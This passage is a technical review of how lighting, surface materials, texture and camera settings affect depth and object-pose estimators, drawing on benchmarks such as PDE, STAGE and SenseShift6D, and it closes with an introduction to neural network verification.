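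### A rendered test of depth estimation

Nugent and colleagues used the first two measures in PDE (Procedural Depth Evaluation), the depth benchmark they released in July 2025. They tested nine depth models on 38 computer-generated scenes, each built around a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. They applied twelve kinds of change, with up to 60 settings each, to produce 13,693 variations. For lighting, they added or removed lamps and changed the lamps' strength, colour temperature and type. They also replaced the material of the main object or of every object in the scene, sometimes with implausible results, such as a chair covered in floor tiles.

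Their main error measure is AbsRel, the difference between predicted and true depth divided by the true depth, averaged over an object's pixels. The tables give no unit, but it must be per cent. AbsRel averages 1.80 over all models, and about 80% of pixels had depths within 2.8% of the truth. If 1.80 were a fraction, an error of 180%, the other 20% of pixels would have to be wrong by about 900% on average. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, lists AbsRel on the same scale, with 3.41 for one of the nine models, MoGe, on a standard set of indoor photographs.

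The instability figures also need a correction. Nugent and colleagues' formula gives a variance, but the values in their tables appear to be standard deviations. In one set of results, the average error is 3.31% or 36.96 cm, depending on the error measure, so the second number is about 11 times the first. The instability also rises by a factor of about 11, from 1.12 to 12.47, whereas a variance would have risen by a factor of about 125. The formula for self-consistency also contains a square that the tabled values seem to lack. The table below therefore treats all the values as plain percentages or percentage points. They are averages over the nine models, except in the last column, which covers only the five models for which Nugent and colleagues could compute self-consistency.

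| Change | Average error | Instability of the error | Average movement of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Material of the object | 1.77 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| Material of everything | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Bars in front of the object | 1.97 | 0.35 | – |
| Camera rolled about its axis | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Focal length and camera distance | 1.94 | 0.55 | – |

Compared pair by pair, swapping every material changed the error twice as much as changing the lighting did, and changed the predictions about 1.4 times as much. The average errors for the two changes are almost identical, so comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference.

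Nugent and colleagues describe the models as very robust to lighting, which is fair for their accuracy, but the predictions were less steady. For the five models in the last column, the average error under changed lighting was 1.57%, and the predictions moved by 1.44%. Changing the lighting therefore moved the predictions almost as far as their average distance from the truth. The errors mostly moved to different places within the object while their average size stayed about the same, as in the example with 95 and 105 cm. Some of this movement may be rendering noise. The July 2025 results don't include a second rendering of an unchanged scene, which would have shown how much.

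The comparison between materials and lighting also depends on how much Nugent and colleagues changed each. Covering a chair in floor tiles is a drastic change, and there is no common scale for choosing an equally drastic change of lamp. The result therefore applies to the ranges they tested and doesn't establish that material generally matters more than lighting.

Before computing the errors, Nugent and colleagues multiplied each predicted depth map by one factor and added one constant to fit it to the true depth on the object's pixels. If a new lamp made a whole chair look 20 cm further away, this adjustment would remove the error. The main results therefore concern the object's shape in depth more than its distance. When the maps are scaled but not shifted, the five models' instability rises from 0.18 to 0.92 points under lighting changes, and from 0.38 to 1.77 under a change of all materials.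 Materials still disturb the predictions about twice as much as lighting does, but both effects are about five times as large. A robot reaching for the chair can't use the true depth to adjust its estimate, so the distance errors would affect it too.

The most accurate model was not the most stable. Over all the changes, including those to the camera and the object's shape, DepthPro had the lowest average error, 1.24%, against 1.40% for UniDepthV2. Its instability was 0.30 points against UniDepthV2's 0.27. Averaging only the three changes of appearance (lighting, the object's material and all materials) gives a more relevant comparison:

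| Model | Average error | Instability | Average movement | Instability without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthPro | 1.18 | 0.29 | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.32 | 0.23 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| MoGe | 1.41 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Metric3D V2 | 1.66 | 0.23 | 1.71 | 0.95 |
| ZoeDepth | 2.35 | 0.35 | 2.90 | 2.06 |

DepthPro is the most accurate, UniDepthV2 and Metric3D V2 have the most stable errors, and MoGe's predictions change the least. Without the shift, Metric3D V2 is the most stable. The differences between the leading models are small, and with only 38 scenes some of them may be due to chance. Accuracy and stability are somewhat related, though, since ZoeDepth is last in every column.

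DepthPro is more accurate partly because other models tend to blend an object's depth with the background's at the object's edges. When Nugent and colleagues ignored pixels near edges, UniDepthV2 and MoGe came close to DepthPro's accuracy, but the stability of the errors improved less clearly. Sharper edges would therefore raise a model's accuracy score without necessarily making the model less sensitive to materials.

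### A generated test of human pose

Kister and colleagues built their test, STAGE, with an image generator. They first released it in 2024 and published a revised version at the conference 3DV in March 2026. The generator turns random noise into a picture, guided by a text prompt and a 3D pose. It receives the pose as a depth map of an unclothed body, a colour code for the body parts and a stick figure.

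Both pictures in a pair use the same pose and starting noise, which keeps the background and other details similar. A typical base prompt describes a person in a T-shirt and trousers in a sunny city centre. The second prompt might replace the T-shirt with a parka or a floral shirt.

The pose estimator then processes both pictures. Kister and colleagues align each predicted skeleton with the intended one and measure the error at the worst joint, because one misplaced hand can change the meaning of a pose. They count the pair as degraded if this error is more than 50 mm larger in the second picture. They began with 1,500 poses from motion capture. After they discarded faulty pictures, the number of poses left ranged from 370 for weather to 1,320 for indoor locations, with 1,085 for clothing texture.

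The table lists the nine estimators by their average joint error on the base pictures, after alignment. The other columns give the percentage of degraded pairs.

| Estimator | Base error (mm) | Clothing texture | Type of clothing | Weather and darkness | Age, gender, ethnicity and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 90.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 17.4 | 12.9 |
| PARE | 89.0 | 18.4 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
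| BEDLAM-CLIFF | 84.2 | 19.4 | 23.4 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| PyMAF-X | 84.0 | 10.6 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| SMPLer-X-B32 | 80.4 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| SMPLer-X-H32 | 76.0 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| HMR 2.0 | 75.2 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| NLF-S | 69.9 | 19.1 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 13.9 |
| NLF-L | 68.0 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 17.3 | 13.5 |

Changing the clothing texture degraded 11% to 29% of pairs, depending on the estimator. NLF-L had the lowest base error, 16 mm below PyMAF-X's, but its texture score was higher, at 18.8% compared with 10.6%. As in PDE, ranking the estimators by accuracy would not have predicted their ranking by sensitivity.

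Kister and colleagues conclude that a large model trained on varied data is less sensitive. The two SMPLer-X networks, which differ in size but share their training data, partly support this. The larger one did better on texture, clothing and weather but slightly worse on locations, scoring 14.4% outdoors and 18.6% indoors, compared with 13.3% and 17.2% for the smaller one. NLF-S and NLF-L scored almost the same despite their difference in size. Kister and colleagues credit PyMAF-X's low scores to a step that repeatedly compares the prediction with the image and corrects it. That is plausible, since PARE had roughly the same training data and scored much worse, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

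### How much of the STAGE score is noise

The share of degraded pairs can't be negative, so random variation always pushes it above zero. In a placebo pair, the prompts differ only in something irrelevant, such as "photo" and "photograph", but the generated pictures still differ slightly. Suppose this makes the worst-joint error vary independently in each picture, with a standard deviation of 30 mm. The difference between the two errors then has a standard deviation of 30√2 ≈ 42 mm, and if it is Gaussian, it exceeds 50 mm in 12% of pairs. If the standard deviation of each error is 40 mm, the figure is 19%. An estimator could therefore get a score like those in the table even if the attribute had no effect.

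Sharing the starting noise makes the two pictures more alike, so the true placebo score is probably lower than it would be for independent pictures. Kister and colleagues report no placebo pairs, so nobody can subtract that score from their results. They show that the scores stabilize after the first few hundred poses, but this means only that the scores are precise. If 12% of placebo pairs count as degraded, testing more pairs will make the estimate of that rate more precise but won't lower the rate.

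All the textures had about the same effect. Kister and colleagues take this to mean that changing the texture matters whatever the new texture is, but a constant level of noise would produce the same pattern.

The results for age, gender and ethnicity allow a rough check on how much of the texture score is noise. If noise is equally strong in every category, it can't account for more than the lowest score in each row of the table. For NLF-L, that leaves at least 18.8 − 13.5 = 5.3 points for texture. The same subtraction gives 5.4 points for HMR 2.0, 5.2 for PyMAF-X and 16.3 for SPIN. So texture probably has a real effect. The assumption of equal noise is uncertain, though, because the categories use different poses and the generator may redraw more of the picture for some attributes than for others.

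The subtraction also makes NLF-L look much less unusual, since its excess for texture is about the same as that of HMR 2.0. Its scores are high in every category, possibly because a more accurate estimator follows the picture more closely, even where the picture departs from the intended pose. If the generator draws an arm 6 cm too high, an estimator that locates the arm correctly will be 6 cm away from the intended pose, and the pair may count as degraded.

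A better measure would count improvements as well as degradations. In placebo pairs, errors should shrink by more than 50 mm about as often as they grow by that much. If a floral shirt increased the error by more than 50 mm in 19% of pairs and reduced it by that much in 12%, the net harm would be 7 percentage points. But a texture that improves estimates for half the people and worsens them for the other half can have a net effect of zero, even though the estimates are sensitive to it. We therefore need both counts for the texture pairs and for the placebo pairs.

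Kister and colleagues use another pose estimator, OpenPose, to discard pictures in which the generator seems to have drawn the wrong pose. They reject a picture if OpenPose places a wrist, elbow, shoulder, knee or ankle more than 50 pixels from its intended position. If a bold pattern makes OpenPose misplace one of these joints by that much, the filter removes the picture even when the pose is right. Such pictures probably cause errors in other estimators too, so removing them may make all the estimators look less sensitive to appearance than they are.

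The filter also lets through some pictures with a wrong pose. If an adult 1.7 metres tall fills the height of a 512-pixel picture, 50 pixels correspond to about 17 cm, more than three times the 50 mm that counts as degradation. The filter works in two dimensions, so it can miss a leg that the generator has drawn too far forward. In a separate test, a strong estimator's error was 13 mm higher on generated copies of real photographs than on the photographs themselves. Part of that gap may come from generated pictures that don't quite match the intended pose.

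Some of the scores also include sensitivity that can't be reduced, because the joints are hidden. Long coats cover them, and Kister and colleagues suspect that tables hiding people's legs cause most of the failures in bars and restaurants. Changing texture is a cleaner test, provided the generator doesn't also change the shape of the clothes.

In preliminary experiments with rendered people, Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023) found in *PoseExaminer* that ordinary clothing and backgrounds mattered less than other factors. They wrapped clothing images around the surface of a 3D body model, so the true pose was known exactly. Their result doesn't directly contradict STAGE, because the other factors included unusual postures, which can cause very large errors. Their clothes also clung to the body, whereas a generator may change a shirt's folds and outline along with its pattern. Running the same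 estimators on rendered pairs that differ only in clothing pattern, and applying Kister and colleagues' 50 mm rule to the results, could settle the question.

### What a sound evaluation reports

Evaluators should first report the noise floor, the amount by which estimates differ when nothing relevant has changed. To measure it with a real object, we can remove the object and put it back without repainting it. With a renderer, we can draw the same scene again with different random noise, and with an image generator, we can change an irrelevant word in the prompt. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm across repeated pictures and 1.3 mm across pictures under different lamps. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the lamps contribute √(1.3² − 0.5²) = 1.2 mm.

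*Illumination-Invariant Active Camera Relocalization for Fine-Grained Change Detection in the Wild* includes such a control, reporting pose errors with and without a difference in lighting. Repeated measurements are also common in industrial testing. *Methodology for evaluating Static six-degree-of-freedom (6DoF) Perception Systems*, by Chang, Hong and colleagues, assesses a pose system's accuracy and precision separately. One of its methods measures the true pose with a laser tracker, and the other uses no external truth. Precision, the scatter of repeated estimates, is the noise floor we need here.

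The evaluation should also give the range of every factor in physical terms where possible. "Varied lighting" could mean two similar office lamps or everything from a dim corridor to direct sunlight. The type of lamp matters as well as its brightness. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the difference between fluorescent and LED lighting can greatly affect 3D imaging systems, and it plans to classify and measure lighting conditions as a basis for standards. Buyers can't compare products without such information. ASTM's *Standard Test Method* for systems that measure the pose of a stationary object (2022) gives this as a reason for a common test, since users otherwise have to rely on the vendor's specifications.

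Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. Suppose a printed mark differs from its background by 60 grey levels, and a network can find it only if the difference is at least 20. Faded ink halves the difference to 30, and so does a dimmer lamp. The network still finds the mark after either change alone, but both changes together reduce the difference to 15, and the network fails to find it. Nugent and colleagues at first changed only one factor at a time, then added combined variations and an experiment with real scenes in the version they presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

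The number of combinations grows quickly. SenseShift6D's five lamp levels, 13 exposure times and nine gains make 585 combinations, even without changes to the paint. When the full grid is too large to test, we can draw random combinations of all the factors, then vary one factor at a time in the most harmful ones to find the cause.

The average can hide rare jumps, such as those between heatmap peaks, so it should come with information about the worst cases. For example, *Matching in the Dark* plots, for each scene, the share of the 48 exposure settings at which the pose error stays below a threshold, as that threshold varies. A similar curve for STAGE would show how much its results depend on its 50 mm threshold.

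Random tests may miss rare failures, so it helps to search for them. Liu and colleagues used search programs that adjust a simulated person to find pictures with large errors. Once a program finds a failure, it tests nearby settings to see how large the region of failure is. The researchers report how often the search succeeds, the size of the regions, and the average and maximum errors inside them. They applied the search mainly to posture and body shape, but their simulator also controls the lamp's position and strength. Optimising textures to cause the largest possible error takes the same idea further. A search gives only a lower limit on the worst error, because a better search might find a larger one. A limit that also covers untested appearances requires either a proof or a large enough random sample.

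Finally, the error should be in units that matter for the task. *Depth2Pose* (2026) evaluates depth models by the accuracy of the camera poses computed with their help, because a small average depth error doesn't guarantee a good pose. For a gripper with 3 mm of clearance on each side, the useful number is how often a change of lamp or paint moves the estimated position by more than 3 mm across the jaws. An error of 5 mm along the jaws might not matter. The effect of a rotation error depends on how far it moves the ends of the part. On a part 20 cm long, a turn of 2° about the centre moves each end by 3.5 mm, enough to make the gripper hit it.

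## What light, camera settings and texture do to object pose

SenseShift6D, a darkroom dataset that Han and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026, provides the most systematic measurements of how light and camera settings affect object pose estimates. Its six household objects include a Pringles can, a tin case and a duck. A script changed the lamps, the exposure, the gain and the mode of a depth camera while each object stood still on a turntable. The four depth modes balance the completeness of the depth map against its reliability.

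No single pose appears under all 1,380 combinations of settings that Han and colleagues count per pose, because the training and test pictures use different exposures and gains. Each of the 251 test poses appears under 420 combinations: five light levels, 21 exposure settings (20 manual and one automatic) and four depth modes. The lamps changed in brightness but never moved or changed colour, so we can learn little from the results about shifting shadows and highlights.

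### Estimators that have never seen the object

GigaPose, SAM-6D and FoundationPose are pretrained on large collections of 3D models and can estimate a new object's pose from a 3D model of it. In the main tests they also received the object's true outline in the image. The score is the area under the recall curve for error thresholds up to 10% of the object's diameter.

With automatic exposure, dim light lowered these estimators' scores by 5 to 10 points. When brightness dropped from 100% to 5%, GigaPose fell from 60.3 to 55.1, FoundationPose from 66.3 to 61.1, and SAM-6D from 74.6 to 65.0. Between 25% and full brightness, no estimator's score varied by more than 2 points. Scores differed far more between objects. Averaged over all light levels, GigaPose scored 74.0 on the tin case and 21.9 on the Pringles can.

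Han and colleagues then tested how much better camera settings could help. Their oracle tries every combination of exposure, gain and depth mode for each pose at each light level, compares the estimates with the true pose, and keeps the best estimate. It raises GigaPose's overall score from 58.9 to 78.9 and its score on the Pringles can from 21.9 to 69.0.

These gains are too large to expect in practice, as Han and colleagues acknowledge by calling the oracle an upper bound. Suppose an estimator can't read the print on a can and guesses its rotation, landing close enough 3% of the time. If it makes 80 independent guesses, one for each setting, the chance that at least one is close enough is

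1 − 0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 91%

The oracle would pick that guess and give a score of 91% to an estimator with no information about the rotation. Real estimates from similar pictures are not independent, so luck adds less than this, but still some. Choosing among the four depth modes, with the colour picture unchanged, doubled GigaPose's score on the Pringles can to 44.0. A depth map can improve the estimates of the can's position and tilt, but it contains no information about rotation around the axis.

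The best fixed setting at each light level gives a more realistic figure. That setting has to work for every pose at that level, so luck affects the result less. The third column of figures below averages the results for these settings over the five levels.

| Estimator | Automatic exposure | Best single setting for everything | Best setting for each light level | Best setting for each pose (oracle) |
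|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaPose | 58.9 | 60.4 | 65.9 | 78.9 |
| SAM-6D | 71.9 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 82.2 |
| FoundationPose | 65.9 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 84.2 |

Matching the camera setting to the light level gains 3 to 7 points, compared with 10 to 18 or 20 for the oracle. Some of the oracle's extra gain may be real, since a shorter exposure can remove a highlight that hides the print in one pose but not in another. The experiment can't separate that benefit from luck. A follow-up could do so by taking every picture twice, choosing the setting on one copy and scoring it on the other.

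### Choosing a setting without knowing the answer

A robot doesn't have the true pose, so it must choose a setting another way. Han and colleagues tested a selector that draws the object's surface in each estimated pose, compares the drawing with the measured depth map, and picks the setting with the fewest mismatched pixels. Using a program to find the object's outline in these tests lowered the starting score by 8 points for SAM-6D, 3 for FoundationPose and 0.3 for GigaPose.

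| Estimator | Automatic exposure | Selector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaPose | 58.6 | 64.8 | 78.3 |
| SAM-6D | 63.8 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| FoundationPose | 63.0 | 64.3 | 83.5 |

The selector achieved about a third of the oracle's gain for GigaPose, two fifths for SAM-6D and almost nothing for FoundationPose. One reason is that it doesn't use colour, so it can't check a can's rotation around its axis.

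A different error measure, ADD-S, supports this explanation. It compares each model point with the nearest point in the true pose, not with the same point, so turning a can around its axis adds no error. FoundationPose's ADD-S score rose from 83.5 to 87.9 with the selector and to 90.5 with the oracle. The selector was therefore fairly good at choosing settings that improved the can's position and tilt, but it couldn't find the ones that corrected its rotation around the axis.

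The method worked much better for three networks trained on the six objects themselves. Their recall at 5% of the object's diameter rose from 80.7% to 91.2% for ZebraPose, from 81.0% to 90.1% for GDRNPP and from 86.9% to 95.5% for HiPose, with oracle values of 94–96%. The method takes extra time because the robot has to take pictures at many settings and estimate a pose from each combination.

### What training on varied settings recovers

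ZebraPose and GDRNPP use only colour images, while HiPose also uses depth. Han and colleagues trained each network in three ways. The first used rendered images and photographs taken at 50% brightness with automatic exposure. The second applied digital augmentation to these images, including large random changes to brightness and contrast. The third replaced the photographs with ones taken at many light levels, exposures and gains. The table gives recall at 5% of the object's diameter for the same 251 test poses.

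| Network | Training | 50% light, automatic exposure | Five light levels, automatic exposure | Five light levels, random manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraPose | Ordinary | 91.2 | 83.8 | 41.3 |
| | Augmented | 81.9 | 79.2 | 52.3 |
| | Varied settings | 85.1 | 84.9 | 65.5 |
| GDRNPP | Ordinary | 91.3 | 81.3 | 42.1 |
| | Augmented | 87.8 | 84.9 | 57.0 |
| | Varied settings | 93.9 | 93.8 | 78.4 |
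| HiPose | Ordinary | 96.8 | 89.6 | 52.9 |
| | Augmented | 96.4 | 96.3 | 83.2 |
| | Varied settings | 96.4 | 96.5 | 94.1 |

After training on varied settings, all three networks were as accurate across the five light levels as at 50% brightness when the camera used automatic exposure. GDRNPP became more accurate in both tests. ZebraPose lost 6 points at 50% brightness and gained only 1 point across the five levels, so its accuracy became more stable mainly because it dropped under familiar light. The outline and shading example has the same trade-off.

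Real variation also helped more than digital augmentation when the settings were random. Multiplying pixel values can darken a picture, but it doesn't reproduce the noise of a short exposure or the way a sensor distorts colours near its limits.

These networks could also use the board the objects stood on, which was printed with markers and turned with the objects. When Han and colleagues removed the markers from the test pictures, GDRNPP's recall on the mouse at 50% brightness fell from 95.1% to 4.9%. The mouse is pale and has few distinctive features, so the network had apparently learned to use the board. Recall stayed at 100% on the spray, which has distinctive print.

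For the mouse, most of the loss in changing light did not come from the markers becoming hard to see. After retraining without markers, GDRNPP still dropped 15 points, from 90.2% at 50% brightness to 75.1% across the five levels. With markers, it dropped 19 points.

### Lost information or excess sensitivity?

Retraining also helps to determine whether a pose estimate fails because the camera lost information or because the network is too sensitive. If the same network design finds the pose in the same test pictures after different training, those pictures must have contained enough information to find it.

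HiPose's results on the duck are the clearest case of excess sensitivity to lighting. After ordinary training, HiPose scored about 86 on the duck at 25% brightness and above, but only 5.9 at 5% brightness. Its recall across the five levels was 80%, which is what we would expect if it succeeded at four levels and failed completely at the fifth. After training with augmentation or with varied settings, recall on the same pictures rose to 98.6%, so nearly all of the failure was due to excess sensitivity. HiPose might have learned to rely on the depth map instead, but GDRNPP, which has no depth map, also improved on the duck, from 84.7% to 97.7%, which suggests that even the dim colour pictures usually contained enough information.

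At random manual settings, varied training raised GDRNPP's recall from 42.1% to 78.4%, so at least 36 points of its original loss came from excess sensitivity. The remaining 15-point gap to its score at 50% brightness could come from more of this sensitivity or from missing information. Some information must be missing, because the shortest test exposure, 9 microseconds, collects less than 1/250 of the light of the longest. HiPose reached 94.1% at the same settings, which suggests that the depth map supplied what the colour images lacked.

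The varied training set was also 3.5 times as large, but its size explains little of the improvement. At 50% brightness, the extra pictures raised accuracy by less than 3 points for GDRNPP and not at all for the other two networks. A more serious limit is that the tests used the same five light levels as training, and only exposures and gains within the trained range. The networks may still fail under light or settings outside that range.

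Exposure time affected accuracy more than gain did. Longer exposures generally helped in dim light, but in bright light the best exposure was shorter, and longer ones sometimes reduced accuracy. This pattern is expected because noise and saturation limit precision.

Dim light explains only a small part of the pretrained estimators' errors. GigaPose scored between 19 and 24 on the Pringles can at every light level, so more light alone would not fix its estimates. Nobody retrained the estimators on these pictures, so there are no retraining results to help identify what limits them.

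### When to ignore texture

Changing the lamp's brightness does not change the object's paint. Jungemeyer and colleagues tested their method, PIXIE, on repainted objects. PIXIE matches a photograph to maps of a 3D model's depth and surface direction, while FoundPose and GigaPose rely on appearance. The table compares the three methods' average recall. None of them used a final refinement step, so the scores are lower than those of complete systems.

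| Test images | PIXIE | FoundPose | GigaPose |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-LESS (plain plastic parts) | 43.7 | 33.8 | 27.3 |
| ITODD (metal parts) | 26.7 | 20.5 | 18.8 |
| TUD-L (eight lighting conditions) | 35.1 | 46.7 | 30.2 |
| LineMOD Occluded (distinctive surfaces, partly hidden) | 19.4 | 39.6 | 29.9 |
| LEGO objects (changed colours and assembly defects) | 78.4 | 53.2 | 11.0 |

Ignoring texture helps when the surface is plain or its colours are unreliable, but it hurts when the surface has useful markings. On TUD-L, where the lighting varies but the objects keep their paint, FoundPose beat PIXIE by almost 12 points, so changing light alone is not a good reason to discard texture.

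The LEGO set contains 695 pictures, with up to seven defective assemblies per object. PIXIE placed 61% of the objects to within 0.5 cm, compared with 12% for FoundPose and 0.3% for GigaPose. When the 3D models included the defects, PIXIE placed 67% that accurately. Ignoring texture did not prevent occasional large failures, however. PIXIE's mean error was still 1.1 cm, about three times its median, and 7% of its estimates were off by more than 5 cm.

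The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of paint. LEGO objects have repetitive shapes that could confuse an appearance-based method in any colour, and the scores combine the three colourings of each object. A direct test would compare each method's estimates for the same object in the same pose across its three colourings.

Geometry-only matching also has trouble with spheres, cylinders and other simple shapes, whose surfaces have few distinctive points. Jungemeyer and colleagues saw this with the ape and the screwdriver in LineMOD Occluded. Low resolution and occlusion made the problem worse, so the missing texture may not account for the whole 20-point gap to FoundPose on that dataset. They suggest combining geometry with appearance, which would let a system use print when an object's shape isn't distinctive enough, but the print could also mislead the system.

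### 3D models with the wrong texture

Packaging redesigns provide a natural experiment on the effect of texture. For *Comparative Evaluation of 3D Reconstruction Methods for Object Pose Estimation* (2024), Burde, Benbihi and colleagues photographed 21 grocery and household products and built new 3D models from the photographs. They used these models to test FoundationPose and MegaPose on the standard YCB-V photographs of the same products. MegaPose is an earlier render-and-compare estimator that uses only colour pictures. Nine products' packaging had changed since the YCB-V photographs were taken, three of them completely, so the texture of their new models did not match those photographs.

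The new models came closer to the accuracy of the original ones for the 12 unchanged products than for the nine changed ones. With MegaPose, the best reconstruction method matched the original models on the unchanged products. Burde and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong texture reduces accuracy. They are probably right, but the two groups differ in other ways. Five of the unchanged products and only one of the changed products have a uniform colour, which makes them easy to reconstruct. The replacements also differed in size from the originals by about 4% on average.

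A second experiment isolates the effect of texture better because it removed the texture and kept the shape. MegaPose's accuracy fell more for products with a lot of print than for those with little. Without texture, the reconstructed models did about as well as the originals, so their shapes were accurate enough and most of the gap between the textured versions came from the texture. The hardest products to reconstruct included a tuna can and a pudding box, which are nearly symmetrical apart from their print. Their small size also made the reconstructed print blurry.

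Sharper textures did not necessarily improve pose estimates. One program produced sharper textures than the reconstruction methods, but with colour errors and sometimes distorted or repeated text, and the resulting poses were no better and often worse. A blurry texture in the right place seems safer than a sharp one with mistakes, perhaps because render-and-compare methods usually work with low-resolution images anyway.

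Wrong texture sometimes does little harm. MegaPose scored 39 on a wooden block when using a reconstructed model with incorrect texture, and 27 when using the original model. The likely reason is size, since *MegaPose* (2022) reports that the original model's dimensions don't match the real block. The paper also shows correct poses for a glue box and a drill whose 3D models had unreadable print, so the estimator doesn't need every detail.

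How much accuracy an estimator loses without texture also depends on the features it compares. *Zero-shot Inexact CAD Model Alignment from a Single Image* (2025) aligns pictures with 3D models that only resemble the pictured objects. Removing the models' textures reduced mean accuracy by 1.0 and 1.7 percentage points in two tests with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained network. With features adapted to represent geometry, the loss was at most 0.2 points. The losses are small with both kinds of features, probably because a model's texture helps little when the model shows a different object from the one pictured.

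### Spacecraft in direct sunlight

Images of spacecraft test pose estimates under much harsher light than a household lamp's. There is almost no air to scatter sunlight, so shadows are black and metal surfaces can produce blinding glare. SPEED+, the dataset behind the sunlamp results of Xie and colleagues, contains laboratory photographs of a model satellite under two kinds of light. Lightbox images have soft light like that reflected from the Earth, and Sunlamp images have a direct beam like the sun's.

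*CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) reports that a network trained on 400 Sunlamp images, together with new views generated from them, had about three times as much error on Lightbox images as on other Sunlamp images. It scored 0.291 on Lightbox and 0.096 on Sunlamp, where the score is the rotation error in radians plus the position error as a fraction of the distance. Lightbox images are usually the easier set, and their softer light should reveal more of the satellite.

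Familiarity with the light therefore probably mattered more than how much the light revealed, which suggests excess sensitivity. But the two sets show different poses, so differences in pose or distance could explain part of the gap. The Lightbox score still allows an average rotation error of up to 17°, compared with at most 5.5° for Sunlamp.

Stronger glare does destroy information. *NeRF-based Spacecraft Reconstruction from Monocular Imagery Under Illumination Variability and Pose Uncertainty* (2026) describes Sunlamp as representing the most challenging light in orbit. But Jawaid, Märtens and Chin point out in *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) that the creators of SPEED+ removed images with severe glare and overexposure. Accuracy on the remaining images may therefore overstate how well a system would work in space.

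Jawaid and colleagues recorded three model spacecraft under a 170,000-lux lamp, and harsh light affected about a third of the frames. A glass prism sent the same view to a colour camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. The event camera can handle a brightness range of about a million to one, compared with roughly 300 to one for the colour camera. In some frames, glare hid most of the satellite from the colour camera while the event camera still showed its structure, and no amount of training could recover those details from the colour image alone.

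The event camera has the opposite weakness, recording little when the satellite hardly moves. The system therefore predicts keypoints from both cameras and uses RANSAC to find a pose that fits as many of them as possible. If the two sets of keypoints are far apart, it uses only the camera whose predictions change less when parts of the network are switched off at random. Without this check, RANSAC can choose a pose that fits a cluster of wrong keypoints from one camera over the correct ones from the other. The two cameras respond differently to light, so glare is unlikely to shift both sets of keypoints in the same way, and comparing them can reveal an error that would go unnoticed with one camera.

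### Textures designed to cause errors

To find larger errors than ordinary paint and lighting cause, researchers use a program to search for a pattern that makes a network's estimate as wrong as possible. *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation* (2022) presented the first such attack on object pose networks. Its altered images fooled all three main types of pose network at the time. Images made to fool one network often fooled others, so switching networks is not a dependable defence.

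The size of the effect is clearer in depth estimation for cars. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024), patterns on a car 7 metres from the camera caused depth errors of more than 7 metres, so the car appeared more than twice as far away as it was. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) covered a car with an optimised texture and reports average errors above 20 metres from some viewing angles. The effect was strongest within about 9 metres and weakened with distance. Printed textures on toy-sized cars also caused errors, so the effect did not depend on perfect digital images.

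Natural changes usually affect depth predictions far less than optimised patterns do, and ordinary paint would almost never match such a pattern by accident. In Nugent and colleagues' rendered scenes, changes of light and material moved depth predictions by about 1.4 to 2% on average. The optimised patterns caused errors of more than 100%, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because Nugent and colleagues tested newer networks and first corrected each prediction's overall scale and offset. Van Dijk and de Croon's tests of MonoDepth, an older network, offer a closer comparison, but even flat colours raised its average error only to about 24%, several times less than the effect of an optimised pattern.

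Some errors from optimised patterns could affect even a perfect estimator. A car painted to look exactly like the road behind it would give a single camera little evidence of its distance. Two cameras should do better, because the paint shifts with the car's surface between their views. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) still designed textures that mislead networks using two cameras, either blending a car into the background or making it seem closer. Unless the pattern makes different parts of the surface look alike, the two views still determine the true distance, and the error comes from how the network matches them.

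Training can reduce the effect, but it may also make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* tested its attack on a depth network that others had strengthened against such patterns. The attack caused smaller errors than it did on the original network, but the strengthened network also made considerable errors on ordinary pictures.

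## Proving a limit on the error for a set of images

Neural network verification, unlike a search for harmful textures, aims for a mathematical proof that covers every image in a chosen set, including images nobody has tested.

### How verification works

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The task is to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For a pose estimator, X might contain every version of a photograph between two brightness levels, and Y every pose within 10° of the true one. A proof would then give a certified bound, a limit on the error that holds for every image in X.

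X usually contains infinitely many images, so a verifier can't run the network on each of them. Instead, it computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output but may also contain outputs the network never produces. If this set lies inside Y, the verifier has proved the property.

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

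y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that tracks only the range of each term computes a range of 0 to 2 for y. In fact y equals |x| and never exceeds 1. The verifier can prove that y stays below 2.5 but not that it stays below 1.5, although both are true, because the separate ranges don't capture the fact that the two terms can't both be large.

Splitting the input range at 0 proves that y stays below 1.5. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is zero, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first term is zero, and y is again at most 1. This method, called branch and bound, splits the inputs or the network's ReLUs into cases whenever the bounds are too loose.

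A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. The verifier that only tracks ranges is sound but not complete. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU, so the search may run out of time.

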